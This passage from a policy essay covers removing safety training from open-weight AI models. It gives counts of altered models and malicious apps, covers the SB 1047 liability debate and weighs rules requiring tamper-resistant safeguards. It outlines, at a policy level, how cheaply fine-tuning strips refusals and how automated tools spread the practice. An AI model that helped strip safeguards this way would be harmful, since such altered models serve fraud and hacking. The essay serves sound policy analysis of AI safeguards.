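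The House chairmen worry mainly about dependence on China. They compare Chinese models to the Chinese telephone equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace, and warn that a model can be harder to trace because people adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. An American model might end the worry about Beijing, but anyone could remove its refusals just as easily.

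### How altered copies spread

People already remove refusals on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 from which someone had deliberately removed the safety training. Other users had republished these models as 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

Deleting an altered model from Hugging Face is ineffective because copies of it remain under other accounts and on other sites. Three accounts did 52 per cent of the republishing, so a website could slow the spread by acting against a few accounts. One of the three has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, but that doesn't remove copies already on people's computers.

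Removing restrictions also became easier. Until November 2025, it took some knowledge of how models work inside, and people published about 89 newly altered models a month. After a tool automated the job, the figure rose to about 338. Applications built on altered models had started to increase in number several months earlier, when the models became easier to download and run. Convenience seems to matter more to the developers of these applications than the number of models available.

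10a Labs found 1,643 such applications and judged 25 per cent explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The other 75 per cent could be used for good or bad purposes, and many were simply chatbots. An AI model sorted them, so the split is approximate. Some people presumably use these models because the originals refused reasonable requests.

The counts measure the supply of altered models, which is weak evidence of how much harm they cause. About 41 per cent of the altered models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and a small model without refusals may still be too weak to help much with a serious crime. But criminals do seem to have obtained more capable open models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek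 model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make developers responsible for copies that other people had altered. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor an altered version posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It would also have required a way to shut the model down.

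A law like this has to decide when an altered model becomes someone else's responsibility. SB 1047 drew the line at fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so repeating the *Deep Ignorance* attack on a model with a trillion parameters would take

6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

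That is less than a ten-thousandth of the bill's threshold. In practice, the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly every version whose refusals had been removed. This would resemble suing Armatix because a thief had defeated the lock on its gun.

Meta, then the leading American publisher of open models, argued that releasing weights would expose developers to legal risks they couldn't control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its developer might have to switch it off. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only models still under the developer's control, which addressed Li's objection but not Meta's.

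Supporters, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought reasonable care was a modest requirement for companies spending $100 million on a model. The developer is also the only party that can act before the weights are public. Whoever removes the refusals later may be anonymous or in another country.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would have missed most of the altered models that 10a Labs counted. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, under 1 per cent of the threshold. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the shutdown duty and the duty of reasonable care.

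If SB 1047 had become law, a developer planning to publish weights could hardly have relied on refusals that someone can remove for a few thousand dollars. It would have had to decide whether the model was safe enough to release without them. That would have given developers a strong reason to leave dangerous material out of the training data. It might also have led some to stop publishing their best models.

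### The case for publishing weights anyway

Supporters of open models say that publishing weights lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Research on tamper resistance depends on this. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models because others had published them, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so others could try to break them. Open weights also keep a few companies from controlling who may use AI. A government order caused Anthropic's customers to lose access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, but nobody can take a downloaded model off a hospital's own computers.

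Moonshot adds that open models help defenders, such as a team checking old software that rarely gets a security review. That is plausible, especially for a small organisation without vetted access to a hosted model, but open models also help attackers. Which side gains more probably depends on how fast defenders can act on what they find. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer, so Moonshot's argument is stronger for hacking than for biology.

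Another argument is that restrictions on open models achieve little because someone else will soon release an equally capable one. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months before. If that gap is typical, a developer that withholds its weights gives defenders about five months and loses customers to rivals that publish theirs. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix their software.

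Filtering the training data avoids part of this conflict, at least for biology. A developer could leave out the most dangerous papers on viruses and still publish a model that writes code and answers customers' questions. Most companies would not miss that knowledge, but biologists would, and some of them could supply the papers to the model themselves.

### Would a tamper-resistance rule discourage proof?

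A legislature that wants to wait until tamper resistance works could pass a law requiring every developer of open models to use an effective safeguard once someone has shown that one exists. This would be an availability trigger like New Jersey's, except that a demonstration would activate the requirement instead of a sale.

The effect on a developer depends on three quantities. Let *b* be what it gains in reputation by publishing a successful result, *c* what the rule would cost it, and *q* the increase in the chance of the rule taking effect because of its result. A developer that considers only its own interests will publish if

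*b* > *q* × *c*

Suppose publication is worth $1 million and the rule would cost the company $20 million in lost customers and extra training. The company will publish only if *q*, the amount by which its result raises the chance of the rule, is less than 5 percentage points. The first convincing proof would probably raise that chance by far more, so the company would be better off not publishing. Once someone else had supplied the proof, *q* would be close to zero and publishing would be safe again. Gun makers had a similar reason to avoid being first. A general duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, could also discourage publication, though less strongly, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on what other developers have shown to be possible.

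New Jersey's problem would not recur in exactly the same form, because many of the people who study tamper resistance don't sell models. O'Brien and colleagues worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so for them *c* is roughly zero. Opponents of a smart gun could stop its first sale by threatening a shop, but stopping researchers from posting a paper is much harder. Companies that sell only hosted models would have a reason to pay for the research, since the rule would burden competitors that release theirs for download. They would also be tempted to exaggerate how well a safeguard works.

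But outside researchers can't supply all the evidence. They can afford to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but only a large developer can train a leading model both with and without a safeguard. Moonshot published that comparison when no law penalized doing so. Under a trigger, the next company in its position might not run the comparison, leaving regulators to guess whether results from small models apply to large ones.

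The legislature would also have to define success more precisely than New Jersey did. For AI, it would need to specify at least how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand, how much ability the model may lose and who tests it. None of the defences in TamperBench would meet a demanding standard. Filtering might meet one for biology if the standard were 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that this is not very much.

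A better rule would require every large developer of open models to report results with and without its safeguards, whether or not the safeguards worked. Developers would then gain nothing by withholding results. They could still test half-heartedly, for example by trying one attack where Hossain and colleagues would try nine with 40 settings each, so independent testers should have access to the model before the weights are public. The legislature could set a fixed date for reviewing all the results together, so that one company's success would not by itself make safeguards compulsory. Some developers might still put less effort into inventing better safeguards if they expected the review to make them compulsory.
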